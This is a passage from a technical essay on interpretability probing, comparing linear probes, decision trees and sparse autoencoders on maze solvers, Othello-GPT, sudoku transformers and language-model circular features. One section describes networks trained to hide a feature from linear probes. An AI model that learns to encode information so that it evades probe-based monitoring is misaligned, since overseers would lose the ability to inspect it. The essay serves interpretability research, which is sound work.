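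The problem is much worse in 512 dimensions. Suppose an edge moves the vector by a distance of 1, spread evenly over all the coordinates, so that each coordinate moves by only 1/√512, or about 0.044. Suppose also that everything else in the vector adds independent, normally distributed variation to each coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best threshold on any one coordinate is then right about 59% of the time. A linear probe adds up all 512 shifts, while the random variation largely cancels. This puts vectors with and without the edge ten standard deviations apart, so the probe almost never makes a mistake.

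A deeper tree doesn't help much. If each split halves the examples, 10,000 examples run out after about 13 splits along any path. Even an ideal classifier given 13 of these coordinates would be right only 79% of the time.

A sparse autoencoder avoids this problem by computing 2,048 weighted sums over the whole vector, so the tree only has to select the right one. Much of the success of Terry's trees is therefore due to the autoencoder. Trees trained on Terry's raw vectors might do far worse, even though the edges are just as present there.

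### Circles in language models

Discussions of whether trained networks actually use codes that a linear probe cannot read usually start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. The weak version says that they do this for some concepts, and the strong version for all concepts.

Circular features are a well-known challenge to the simplest picture, in which each concept has one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the autoencoder features of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by the similarity of their directions, then plotted the activations that each group rebuilt. In both models, one group showed the seven days of the week in order around a circle, and another showed the months. The autoencoders had spread each circle over several features,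 so someone examining the features one at a time could easily have missed it.

Engels and colleagues also tested models on questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 weekday questions and 143 month questions correctly. In early layers, moving an activation to a different day's place on the circle affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

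The circle of days differs from the ring code in the table. A linear probe fails on the ring code because the "no" examples lie inside the ring, whereas here the probe has to tell points on the circle apart. It can pick out any single day. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Monday's projection onto its own direction is 1 and the next highest is about 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. Within the plane, a linear probe cannot pick out a scattered set such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because the line from Monday to Wednesday crosses the line from Tuesday to Thursday. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat subspace, but they object to the idea that every feature has only one dimension.

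Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, that Llama-3.1-8B has circles for days and months but does its sums elsewhere. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. A set of 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, does the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

They trained linear probes on the activations to predict the sine and cosine of the sum a + b with various periods, and period 2 was one of those they could recover reliably. Period 2 distinguishes odd sums from even ones. Whether a + b is odd is the XOR of whether a is odd and whether b is odd, so the model has computed an XOR and stored the result where a linear probe can read it.

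Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between neighbouring days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Tuesday" moved slightly towards Monday. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. Most of the variation with clock time lay along a separate direction, at 88 degrees to the plane of the circle. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large move off the circle, along the direction from early to late, changed it by more than an hour.

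Their results for uncertainty look more like a real ring code. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation lay in the direction of one of them, but 21–27% closer to the centre than for a definite prompt. Confident examples surround uncertain ones in that plane, so a linear probe for confidence across all seven days would struggle. But the plane is only two of the model's 4,096 dimensions, and the others may carry confidence in a simpler form.

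Context also makes it harder for a probe confined to the plane to tell the days apart. In 16-token excerpts from the web, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. Most of this scatter came from shifts that moved all seven days together. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted each context's average, the scatter fell to 0.23. A linear probe on the whole vector could correct for these shifts if they also appeared in directions outside the plane.

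### Codes that use size

The clearest example of a trained network with a code that linear probes cannot read comes from recurrent networks rather than transformers. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols from a set of 30. GRUs read one token at a time and store all their memory in a single vector. All the networks learned the task, repeating between 95% and 100% of sequences exactly.

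The smallest networks stored every symbol in a sequence along the same directions and marked its position by magnitude, with the first symbol the largest and each later one smaller. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the first symbol before it can read the second.

A two-layer onion can be stored in one number, h = 2a + b, where a and b are each 0 or 1, so h is 0, 1, 2 or 3. A single threshold can read a, which is 1 exactly when h > 1.5. No single threshold can read b, because it alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 as h increases. A decision tree can read b with three thresholds on h, which is why the argument about Terry needed one threshold as well as one feature.

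Csordás and colleagues tested which code each network used by changing symbols inside the final vector and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. They ran the test under three assumptions about the code. When they assumed separate directions for each place, they replaced about half of the symbols at once, which makes the first row below a somewhat harder test. For the other two assumptions, they changed one symbol at a time.

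| Numbers in the vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each place | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate directions for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the two smallest network sizes, only the onion edits worked. Neither linear probes nor a small neural network used as a probe could decode the sequence from the 64-number networks, but a probe that peeled off one symbol at a time was almost perfect. So even a flexible probe can miss a code if the probe's form doesn't match how the network stored the information.

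Maze transformers probably don't use onion codes. The small GRUs lacked space for a separate direction for each symbol in each place, since 30 symbols in nine places would need 270 directions and their vectors had only 64 numbers. Hallway has 128 numbers, and a 6×6 grid has only 60 possible edges, so there is room for one direction per edge. Csordás and colleagues also point out that an onion code suits reading a list in order but doesn't allow access in arbitrary order, which a maze solver needs for its edges. They suspect that similar codes could appear in transformers, but they didn't test any.

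### A network built to hide a feature

In 2026 BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, published a small network as a puzzle. A frozen sentence encoder turns each sentence into 384 numbers, and a few more layers use them to predict eight yes-or-no facts, such as whether the sentence mentions food or a country. Solvers had to find which of these facts one 64-number hidden layer stored in an unusual way.

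One solver's linear probes reached an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven of the eight facts, but only 0.487 for whether a sentence mentioned a country, which is no better than guessing. A small neural network reached 0.987 for country on the same activations. In one plane, sentences that mentioned a country lay near the centre and the rest lay further out, which is the ring code with the labels swapped. Most of the signal ran along one axis, close to the one for food. The side of the middle on which a sentence fell showed whether it mentioned food, and its distance from the middle showed whether it mentioned a country. Squaring the projection onto that axis gave an AUC of 0.976 for country.

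A linear probe could read country both before and after this point. Just before the layer set its negative values to zero, the probe relied mostly on 53 numbers that were negative for nearly every sentence. Setting these to zero left only the ring. The next layer then rebuilt a linear signal from units facing away from the centre in different directions, each active on the outer side of a line. The sum of these units approximates distance from the centre, much as f₁ + f₂ did above for a single axis.

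The solver who traced this suspected that someone had trained the network to defeat linear probes at that layer. Another solver trained a new network against a linear adversary. A linear probe then had an AUC of 0.519, and a nonlinear probe had 0.974. So a network can learn a ring code, but these networks are weak evidence that one arises when nobody trains for it.

### The case for expecting linear codes

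Storing facts linearly is useful in a transformer because queries, keys, values and the first step of each feed-forward block are all weighted sums of the residual stream. If an early layer writes a fact along one direction, any later layer can use it immediately, whereas a fact stored as a ring or an XOR takes extra units to unpack.

Linear probes also have a strong practical record. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They fitted logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, to the raw activations and to selected autoencoder features. Probes on the raw activations did better on average, including when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. With plenty of balanced data, they chose the method that did best in validation for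 each dataset. The candidates included nearest neighbours, boosted trees and small neural networks on the raw activations. Probes on autoencoder features did best on only 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding them to the candidates slightly lowered the average test score.

This weakens the case that Spies and colleagues make for autoencoders over linear probes, at least when the aim is to decode a fact, but it doesn't settle how common nonlinear codes are. The probes on autoencoder features were also logistic regressions, so the main comparison is between two kinds of input, not between linear and nonlinear boundaries. Kantamneni and colleagues also describe their collection as linear probing datasets, so it may over-represent facts that linear probes can read.

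A nonlinear code could explain why the wall probes found so little in hallway, but it is more likely that the path-start vector doesn't contain the full map or that the probes were trained to predict the wrong variable. The clear examples of nonlinear codes come from very small recurrent networks that were short of space and from networks that someone probably trained to hide a fact. Hallway had room for its edges, and nobody trained it to hide them.

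## Other reasons a linear probe fails: the wrong variable, the wrong position, a poor fit

A linear probe can also fail on a network that stores everything linearly. The researcher may have probed for a variable that the network doesn't store, looked at a position that the information never reaches, or fitted the probe badly.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best-known example comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white pieces on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's pieces that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network saw only lists of moves, but its top-rated move was illegal just 0.01% of the time. The team then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square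 was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly and probes with one hidden layer did well, so they concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels: "mine" for the pieces of the player about to move, "yours" for the opponent's, and "empty". With these labels, linear probes could classify almost every square correctly. The table gives the error rate at each probe's best layer.

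| Probe | Labels | Error, 2022 study | Error, 2023 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tried | 0.4% |

Colour is hard for a linear probe because it depends on the owner and the turn together. Let m be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and 0 if it doesn't, and let t be 1 on white's turn and 0 on black's. The piece is black if exactly one of m and t is 1. Colour is therefore the XOR of m and t, and no flat boundary can separate the two values of an XOR.

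Most of the 75–80% of squares that the linear probes classified correctly were empty. In the data of Li and colleagues, always guessing "empty" was wrong about 47% of the time. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each piece at random would be wrong on half of that 47%, or 23.5%. The linear probes' two measured error rates fall on either side of this figure.

Nanda found the clue to the right labels in a single neuron, as he describes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. On odd moves, the neuron seemed to respond to a white piece on D1 with a black one on E2, and on even moves to the same pattern with the colours swapped. When Nanda trained linear probes for colour on only odd moves, or only even ones, they were nearly perfect. They also worked reasonably well on the other moves if he reversed their predictions. He suspects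 that the nonlinear probe had read m and t and combined them.

Both inputs to the XOR are indeed available to a linear probe. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, trained a similar network and read the owner of each square with over 97% accuracy in layers 5 to 8, and the turn with over 99%. (The turn isn't just a matter of odd and even moves, because a player with no legal move has to pass.)

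The new labels look obvious in hindsight because, as Zhang, Hazineh and Chiu point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, the rules for a legal move depend only on which pieces are yours and which are your opponent's. But people who knew the network well disagreed beforehand. Nanda reports that Wattenberg, who worked on both studies, expected a truly nonlinear representation, while Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, predicted a linear one underneath.

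Nanda and colleagues give an example of the same ambiguity from physics. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear, even though it is linear in squared distance.

A decision tree would need features for both m and t to read colour, and a greedy algorithm might fail to find the right splits, as with any XOR. If the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead, the tree would need only the feature for m.

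Nothing in the maze tasks alternates like the turn in Othello. Probing for edges instead of walls makes no difference, because reversing the signs of w and b turns a probe for one into a probe for the other. So no obvious XOR explains why the wall probes fail in hallway. The probes could still be targeting the wrong variable if hallway represents something other than individual walls.

### Rows, columns and boxes

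A network trained on sudoku shows how this can happen. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles, each written as a list of clues followed by a solver's steps. The transformer solved 97.5% of new puzzles. They then used three sets of labels to fit linear probes to the vector at the marker that ends the clues.

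| Label | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | 80% |
| Could this digit still go in this cell? | 729 | 100% |
| Is this digit already in this row, column or box? | 243 | 100% |

The 100% scores are stricter than they look, since a probe set got credit only when a whole group of related answers was right.

The middle row follows from the bottom one. A digit can still go in an empty cell if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box. If r, c and b are 1 when the digit is present in the row, column and box respectively, and 0 otherwise, the condition is r + c + b < 0.5, which a linear probe can test.

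The probes' weights fit this explanation well. Suppose the weights for a cell are the sum of three directions, one each for its row, column and box, all equally long and at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between two cells' weights would then be 1/3 if the cells share one of the three, 2/3 if they share two, and 0 if they share none. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33, about 0.65 and nearly 0.

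The same 243 facts don't determine which digit is in a cell. Suppose one board has 5s in row 1, column 1 and row 4, column 2, and another has them in row 1, column 2 and row 4, column 1 instead. The boards differ only in those four cells, and the 5s occupy the same two rows, columns and boxes, so all 243 answers are the same. Given only those answers, neither a linear probe nor a tree could tell the boards apart.

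The network also uses these directions. On 300 boards, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the activation's components along the three directions relevant to the digit that the network was about to place. The replacements came from the next step, when the digit was already on the board. This changed the network's top prediction in 99% of cases.

The network still has information about single cells. Each clue is one token that names a cell and its digit, so a later layer can look up a cell's contents at the clue's own position. The 80% applies to the marker after the clues, which corresponds in sudoku to the path-start position in a maze.

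### What might a maze solver track?

At a semicolon, the simplest alternative to representing "edge present" is to label each of the two cells just read. A 5×5 grid has 25 cells and 40 possible edges. A network might store "this edge touches (1,1)" and "this edge touches (0,1)" as separate facts, and a decision tree would need two splits to combine them. Terry apparently combines them into a single feature, since its trees needed only one feature per edge.

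While the network writes a path, a more useful variable is which neighbours are reachable from the current cell. This needs at most four yes-or-no values at a time, and it would suit hallway, whose adjacency head attends to exactly those neighbours. Hallway's single-step results are consistent with this: on 6×6 corridor mazes, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that it predicted 97.3% of path tokens correctly, excluding the ends of the path, but only 71.5% of first moves. Following a corridor takes only local information, whereas choosing the first move requires knowing where the corridor leads. A network with a good map of the whole maze should predict first moves more accurately.

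Hallway also doesn't need a map to predict the next token at the path-start position, because that token is always the origin, which the network can copy from the description. A map there would be useful only if later layers or positions used it.

Near the output, the best variable to look for is the next move itself. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studied small transformers trained on random walks that had to reach a fixed point after 20 steps. Just after the first attention block, linear probes could read the walker's position and the time step, but they could not cleanly read the odds of each next move until near the output.

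The probes recovered the position in an unexpected form, as x/t, y/t and log t, where t is the number of steps so far. This makes sense because attention weights sum to 1, so a head that attends equally to t moves computes their average rather than their total. A linear probe for x itself should do worse on walks of mixed lengths, because x is the product of t and x/t.

Nanda and colleagues found that a network can also make predictions without computing its whole map. Late in a game, their Othello network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board, and its board probes became less accurate. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough to find legal moves when few squares are empty. Corridor mazes may allow similar shortcuts, so I think it's plausible that hallway's probes failed because they looked for the wrong variable. This can't explain why intervening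 along a probe's direction fails to change a path when the probe reads the edges well.

### Edges that disappear in a sum

A probe with the right label can also fail because it reads the wrong position. For example, a network could give each of the four cells of a unit square its own vector coordinate, in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1). If a semicolon stores an edge as the sum of its two cell vectors, as in the earlier toy network, then the semicolon for (0,0) ↔ (0,1) stores (1, 1, 0, 0), and a linear probe can read each edge at its own semicolon.

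Now suppose that a later position adds up the semicolons' vectors with equal weights and does nothing else to them. Compare a maze that has the square's two horizontal edges with one that has its two vertical edges:

```
horizontal   (1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)
vertical     (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)
```

The sums are identical, so no probe can tell the two cases apart, not even a decision tree or a sparse autoencoder followed by a tree.

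This can also happen with complete mazes that depth-first search can generate. Both of these have eight edges:

```
(0,0)---(0,1)---(0,2)        (0,0)   (0,1)---(0,2)
                  |            |       |       |
(1,0)---(1,1)   (1,2)        (1,0)   (1,1)   (1,2)
  |               |            |               |
(2,0)---(2,1)---(2,2)        (2,0)---(2,1)---(2,2)
```

The pooled vector contains only each cell's number of openings, which is the same in both mazes: one each for (0,0) and (1,1), and two for every other cell. But the path from (0,0) to (1,1) begins by going right in the first maze and down in the second. A network that relied on this vector alone could not determine the first step.

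Stan's separate heads for even and odd cells wouldn't remove the problem. A cell's parity is fixed, so the cell would contribute the same vector for every edge it belonged to.

Unequal weights help a decision tree but not a linear probe. If the path-start position gives one semicolon a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4, the horizontal pair gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6), depending on the order of the edges in the text. The vertical pair gives (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6). Shuffling the edges has therefore turned a linear code into an XOR, which a tree can solve by testing the first two coordinates. A linear probe can't, because the two vectors for each pair average to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

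A network can avoid this problem by combining each edge's two cells before pooling. In the square, a feed-forward unit at the semicolon that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is active only for the edge (0,0) ↔ (0,1). If every edge has its own unit, the pooled vector represents each edge separately, and a linear probe can read them all. Jirpy may well do something like this, since its wall probes worked at the path-start position and peaked at layer 2. One layer could combine the cells and the next could pool the edges, though nobody has traced this in jirpy.

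Pooling could explain why linear probes fail on hallway even if the model encodes edges linearly. The edges might be linearly readable at its semicolons but get mixed together, or never arrive, at the path-start position. Pooling might also explain the middling scores of other weak models. A linear probe could beat guessing by using each cell's number of openings, because the cells at both ends of an open edge tend to have more openings than those beside a wall. The trees on Stan and Terry can't show whether pooling is the cause, because Spies and colleagues trained them at the semicolons, where pooling has not yet affected the edges.

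A position can also be too early. A complete 5×5 maze has 24 open edges out of 40 possible ones. Halfway through the list, only 12 of the open edges have appeared. Of the other 28 possible edges, 12 are open and 16 are walls, so a probe for the whole maze would do best by predicting "wall" for each. Its accuracy would be (12 + 16) / 40 = 70%, or somewhat higher if it used the rule against loops. A decision tree would have the same limit at that position.

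### Faults in the fit

Even with the right variable and position, a probe can end up with bad weights. The wall probes of Ivanitskiy and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead of a trainable b, so they always classified the zero vector as "open". Suppose a single activation is 2 when there is a wall and 3 when there isn't. The probe would need 2w > 0.5 and 3w ≤ 0.5, which is impossible. A probe that predicts a wall when wx + b > 0 could separate the two cases with w = −1 and b = 2.5.

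Leaving out b probably did little harm. If some other coordinate is always 1, the probe can use that coordinate's weight in place of b. Every vector at the path-start position begins with the same token vector, which may well provide such a constant. Nanda and colleagues' Othello probes also had no b, and they reached 99.6% accuracy. A decision tree never has this problem because it learns its thresholds from the data.

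Too few examples can do more damage. Suppose that vectors with and without an edge form two equally common, normally distributed clouds in 512 dimensions, with the same spread in every direction and centres four standard deviations apart. The best possible linear probe is right 97.7% of the time. A simple way to fit one is to use the direction from one class's average training vector to the other's, with a threshold halfway between. With n training examples, its accuracy is about

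Φ(4 / √(4 + 512/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 91% for 100 examples, 97.0% for 1,000, and within 0.1 points of the best for 10,000.

Too little training data may explain part of the sudoku result. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained their probes on 5,120 puzzles. If a typical puzzle has 25 clues, a given cell is filled in about 1,580 puzzles, and a given digit appears there in about 175. Those are few examples for a vector of 576 numbers. The 80% might therefore rise with more puzzles, which would weaken the contrast between cells and rows.

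If the autoencoder has already found the right direction, a one-feature tree has to choose only a feature and a threshold. When data are scarce, it could therefore outperform a linear probe even on a perfectly linear code. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that linear probes on raw activations did better on average even with scarce data. For the maze trees, 10,000 examples per edge should be plenty. Ivanitskiy and colleagues don't say how many mazes they used to train their wall probes, but hallway's probes needed fewer examples than jirpy's because hallway's vectors have only 128 numbers.

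Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, protects against overfitting, but too strong a penalty can make a probe fail, especially if its threshold is fixed. Suppose x is 1 for a wall and 0 for an opening, and the probe predicts a wall when wx is above 0.5. A researcher fits wx to x by least squares with a penalty of λw². With N wall examples, the best weight is N / (N + λ). If λ is larger than N, the weight is below 0.5 and the probe never predicts a wall, although x gives the answer exactly. With a trainable bias b and equal classes, the same penalty would cause no errors. Trees have no weights to shrink, but a strict limit on their depth can stop them from combining two features.

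A shift between training and test data can make a good direction look useless. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained row, column and box probes at the end of the clues, then applied them unchanged to later steps. As the grid filled up, the share of completely correct answers fell towards zero. But the AUC stayed at about 1.0 for probes from layers 4 to 7, so their directions still ranked the examples correctly. Only the thresholds were wrong, because the probes had learned them on much emptier grids.

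The scoring made the collapse look worse, because all 27 answers about a digit had to be right. If each answer were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 27 would be right only 6% of the time. A tree with fixed thresholds could fail in the same way, although a feature that is exactly zero in most cases leaves a wide margin for its threshold.

A change in the mazes, such as a larger grid, can affect the network as well as the probe. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that jirpy solved 82.4% of 6×6 depth-first mazes exactly but only 29.3% of 7×7 ones. If wall probes trained on jirpy did badly on 7×7 mazes, new thresholds might not help, because jirpy might not have formed a correct map of the maze.

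Most of these faults would have affected jirpy's probes too, and those worked, so a poor fit is a weak explanation for hallway's result unless the fault is specific to hallway. The best candidate is unequal classes. In the earlier example of a 12-cell corridor on a 6×6 grid, only 22 of the 120 inner labels (18%) are "open". Suppose the activations contain a weak signal, with the two classes' average scores one standard deviation apart. The most accurate threshold would then miss 84% of the openings and be 82.7% accurate, barely better than the 81.7% from always guessing "wall". The AUC would be 0.76, well above chance. A tree trained on the same unequal classes would also mostly answer "wall", but Spies and colleagues trained theirs on equal numbers of examples with and without each edge. If the team fitted hallway's probes on corridor mazes, calculating their AUC would show whether the probes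 had found a signal like this despite their low accuracy.

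## Telling a failed probe from a missing representation

The claim that a network represents an edge can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the activations contain information about the edge, so that someone with unlimited data and computing power could use them to work out whether the edge is open. A stronger claim is that a particular kind of probe can extract this information. The strongest is that the network encodes the edge in a form that its later layers use. A failed linear probe is direct evidence only about what linear probes can extract.

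Information can be present and still be nearly impossible to extract. Suppose a network packed a whole 5×5 maze into one activation, as a binary fraction with one digit for each of the 40 possible edges:

h = 0.e₁e₂e₃ … e₄₀

The number h contains the entire maze, but it works like the earlier onion code with 40 layers. A linear probe can read only e₁. A decision tree needs 1,023 thresholds to read e₁₀, because the tenth digit changes that many times as h goes from 0 to 1. Extracting the edges from h would be just as hard for later layers of the network.

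Information can also be easy to extract but make no difference to what the model does next. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed features of the language model Gemma-2-2B that contributed to a linear probe for toxicity but not to the model's choice of next token. The probe's average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the next token never changed. The researchers had deliberately picked features outside the circuit for that token, so this shows only that the probe's score can change without changing the next token. Toxicity may still affect what the model writes later.

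### What the argument for a nonlinear code assumes

The linear probe failed to find the maze edge, and the decision tree found it. Inferring from this that the network represents the edge nonlinearly requires several premises that nobody has established together.

A failed probe can be compared with a successful one only if both had the same task, with the same activations, labels and examples. The probes in the maze papers didn't, because the failure comes from the path-start position in hallway and the successes come from semicolons in Stan and Terry.

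It must also be true that the linear probe failed because no flat boundary exists. For the hallway model, probing for the wrong variable, probing at the wrong position or setting the threshold badly would explain the failure at least as well.

Next, the tree must have needed its nonlinearity. Terry's one-feature trees apparently didn't, and whether Stan's did is still open.

Finally, the tree must have decoded the edge directly from the activations rather than inferring it from other facts encoded there. This premise gets the least attention, and mazes without loops clearly show how it can fail.

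### How a probe can work out an edge that the network never stored

Here is the 3×3 maze from the earlier example as a picture, with a circle for each cell and a line for each open edge:

```
column    0     1     2

row 0     o-----o-----o
                |     |
row 1     o-----o     o
          |           |
row 2     o-----o     o
```

The top-left square of four cells has three open edges. The fourth edge, between (0,0) and (1,0), must be a wall, because opening it would form a loop, and depth-first mazes have no loops. Suppose a network stores one feature for each of the other 11 possible edges at the path-start position, but nothing about this one. A tree can test the features for the three neighbouring edges and predict a wall when all three are open. It would be right whenever it used this rule, and someone looking only at its accuracy might conclude that the network represented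 the fourth edge.

The same rule gives the walls to the right of and below (1,1). Opening the last wall, between (2,1) and (2,2), would close a longer loop through eight of the nine cells. In a complete maze, opening any wall creates a loop, so the edges are redundant. A 5×5 grid has 40 possible edges but only 557,568,000 complete layouts without loops, so the whole maze carries at most about 29 bits of information, compared with 40 if the edges were independent.

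Linear probes can exploit this redundancy as well. "All three are open" is a binary AND, so a linear probe can test for it. In a complete 5×5 maze there is an even simpler rule. Exactly 24 edges are open, so

missing edge = 24 − (sum of the other 39)

where each edge counts as 1 if it is open and 0 if it isn't. This is a weighted sum, so a linear probe can recover an edge that the network never stored. The rule is fragile, though. If each feature is off by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors in the sum have a standard deviation of about 0.62, and the probe is right only 79% of the time.

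There are also cases where a tree can do the inference exactly and a linear probe can't. An edge in the middle of the grid is a side of two squares, and it must be a wall if either square has its other three sides open. Here are four situations that can all occur inside a larger maze, with 1 for open:

| Other sides of the left square | Other sides of the right square | Shared side |
|---|---|---|
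| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | must be a wall |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | must be a wall |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | can be open |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | can be open |

The top two rows average to one half in every place, and so do the bottom two. If the shared side is open in both of the bottom rows, a tree can get all four cases right from these six features but no linear probe can, even though the network has not stored the edge in any form.

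This objection doesn't apply to the trees for Stan and Terry. Those trees tested one or two features at a semicolon where a single edge had just arrived, so they had nothing to infer the edge from. The objection would matter a great deal for trees at the path-start position, where a network might have gathered most of the maze. Even there, a probe can only fill gaps in a map that is otherwise present.

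### How strong should a probe be?

Researchers who study language faced the same problem years before anyone probed a maze solver. If a powerful probe predicts each word's grammatical role from a network's activations, the network may represent the grammar, or the probe may have learned it from its training labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. A control task has the same inputs and the same set of possible answers as the real task, but the answers are random. For part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Nothing about grammar helps with this, so the probe has to memorise the tags. They then defined

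selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. The hidden layer of the larger neural probe had 1,000 units.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural, one large hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural, one much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

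The large neural probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and over 21 points on the random one, so its extra power went mostly into memorising. Hewitt and Liang also found that dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did little to make them more selective, while a small hidden layer worked well. They suggest that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn as well as on the representation.

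On a harder task, finding which word each word in a sentence depends on, a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9% accuracy, against 89.0% for a bilinear probe, the nearest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words. The researchers took this as a sign that the simpler probe can't extract some information about sentence structure, and they didn't conclude that everyone should use linear probes.

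Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy: always use the best probe available. In their view, probing estimates the mutual information between the label T and the activation R, which is the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody knows the true probabilities p(T | R), so a probe supplies an approximation, q(T | R). The probe's cross-entropy is

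H(T | R) + (average divergence of q from p)

and the divergence is never negative. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a figure that can fall short of the mutual information but can't exceed it, at least when measured on enough new data. A better probe gives a tighter bound, and a deliberately weakened one just gives a worse estimate. On this account there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a probe that finds the structure in the activations.

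The argument is sound, but it concerns whether information is present, not how it is stored. A network's activations are computed from its input, so they can't contain more information about a label than the input does. The maze's text determines every edge, so a trained network can at best preserve all of that information, and even an untrained one may lose very little. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that part-of-speech labelling is "not a very informative probing task". For mazes, the strongest available probe is the right tool for finding out whether an edge has reached the path-start position, but we can learn little from its score about how the edge is stored there.

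Control tasks can make a probe look less selective than other tests suggest. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts to the language model itself instead of a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This small gap made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper ranked it as the most selective. The paper explains that control tasks rest on the assumption that activations can't help predict random labels, but activations that identify a word do help if every word has a fixed random tag.

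This problem would be severe at a maze's semicolons. Suppose someone gave each of the 40 possible edges in a 5×5 grid a random yes-or-no label and trained a linear probe to predict the label of the edge just listed. If each edge has its own direction, as seems to be the case in Terry, the probe can add up the directions of all the "yes" edges and get every answer right. Its selectivity would be zero because the network represents the edges so cleanly.

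The result would still be informative, because it could distinguish a network that has a direction for each edge from one that only adds the vectors of the edge's two cells. With such sums, the two horizontal sides of a unit square have the same total as the two vertical sides, so no linear probe can separate them if the horizontal sides have one label and the vertical sides have the other. A random labelling does this to any given square with a chance of one in eight, and a 5×5 grid has 16 squares, so nearly nine out of ten random labellings would contain at least one such square. A perfect score on several random labellings would be good evidence that each edge has its own direction.

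### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Two other proposals replace accuracy with a number of bits. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how short a message could convey all the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that predicts the labels well makes the message short, because a label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. In what they call the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block of t₁ labels goes without any help from a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block:

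length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation, earlier blocks)

The sum covers every label after the first block, including the early ones, so a probe that needs a lot of data has a longer code even if it eventually predicts as well as one that needs less.

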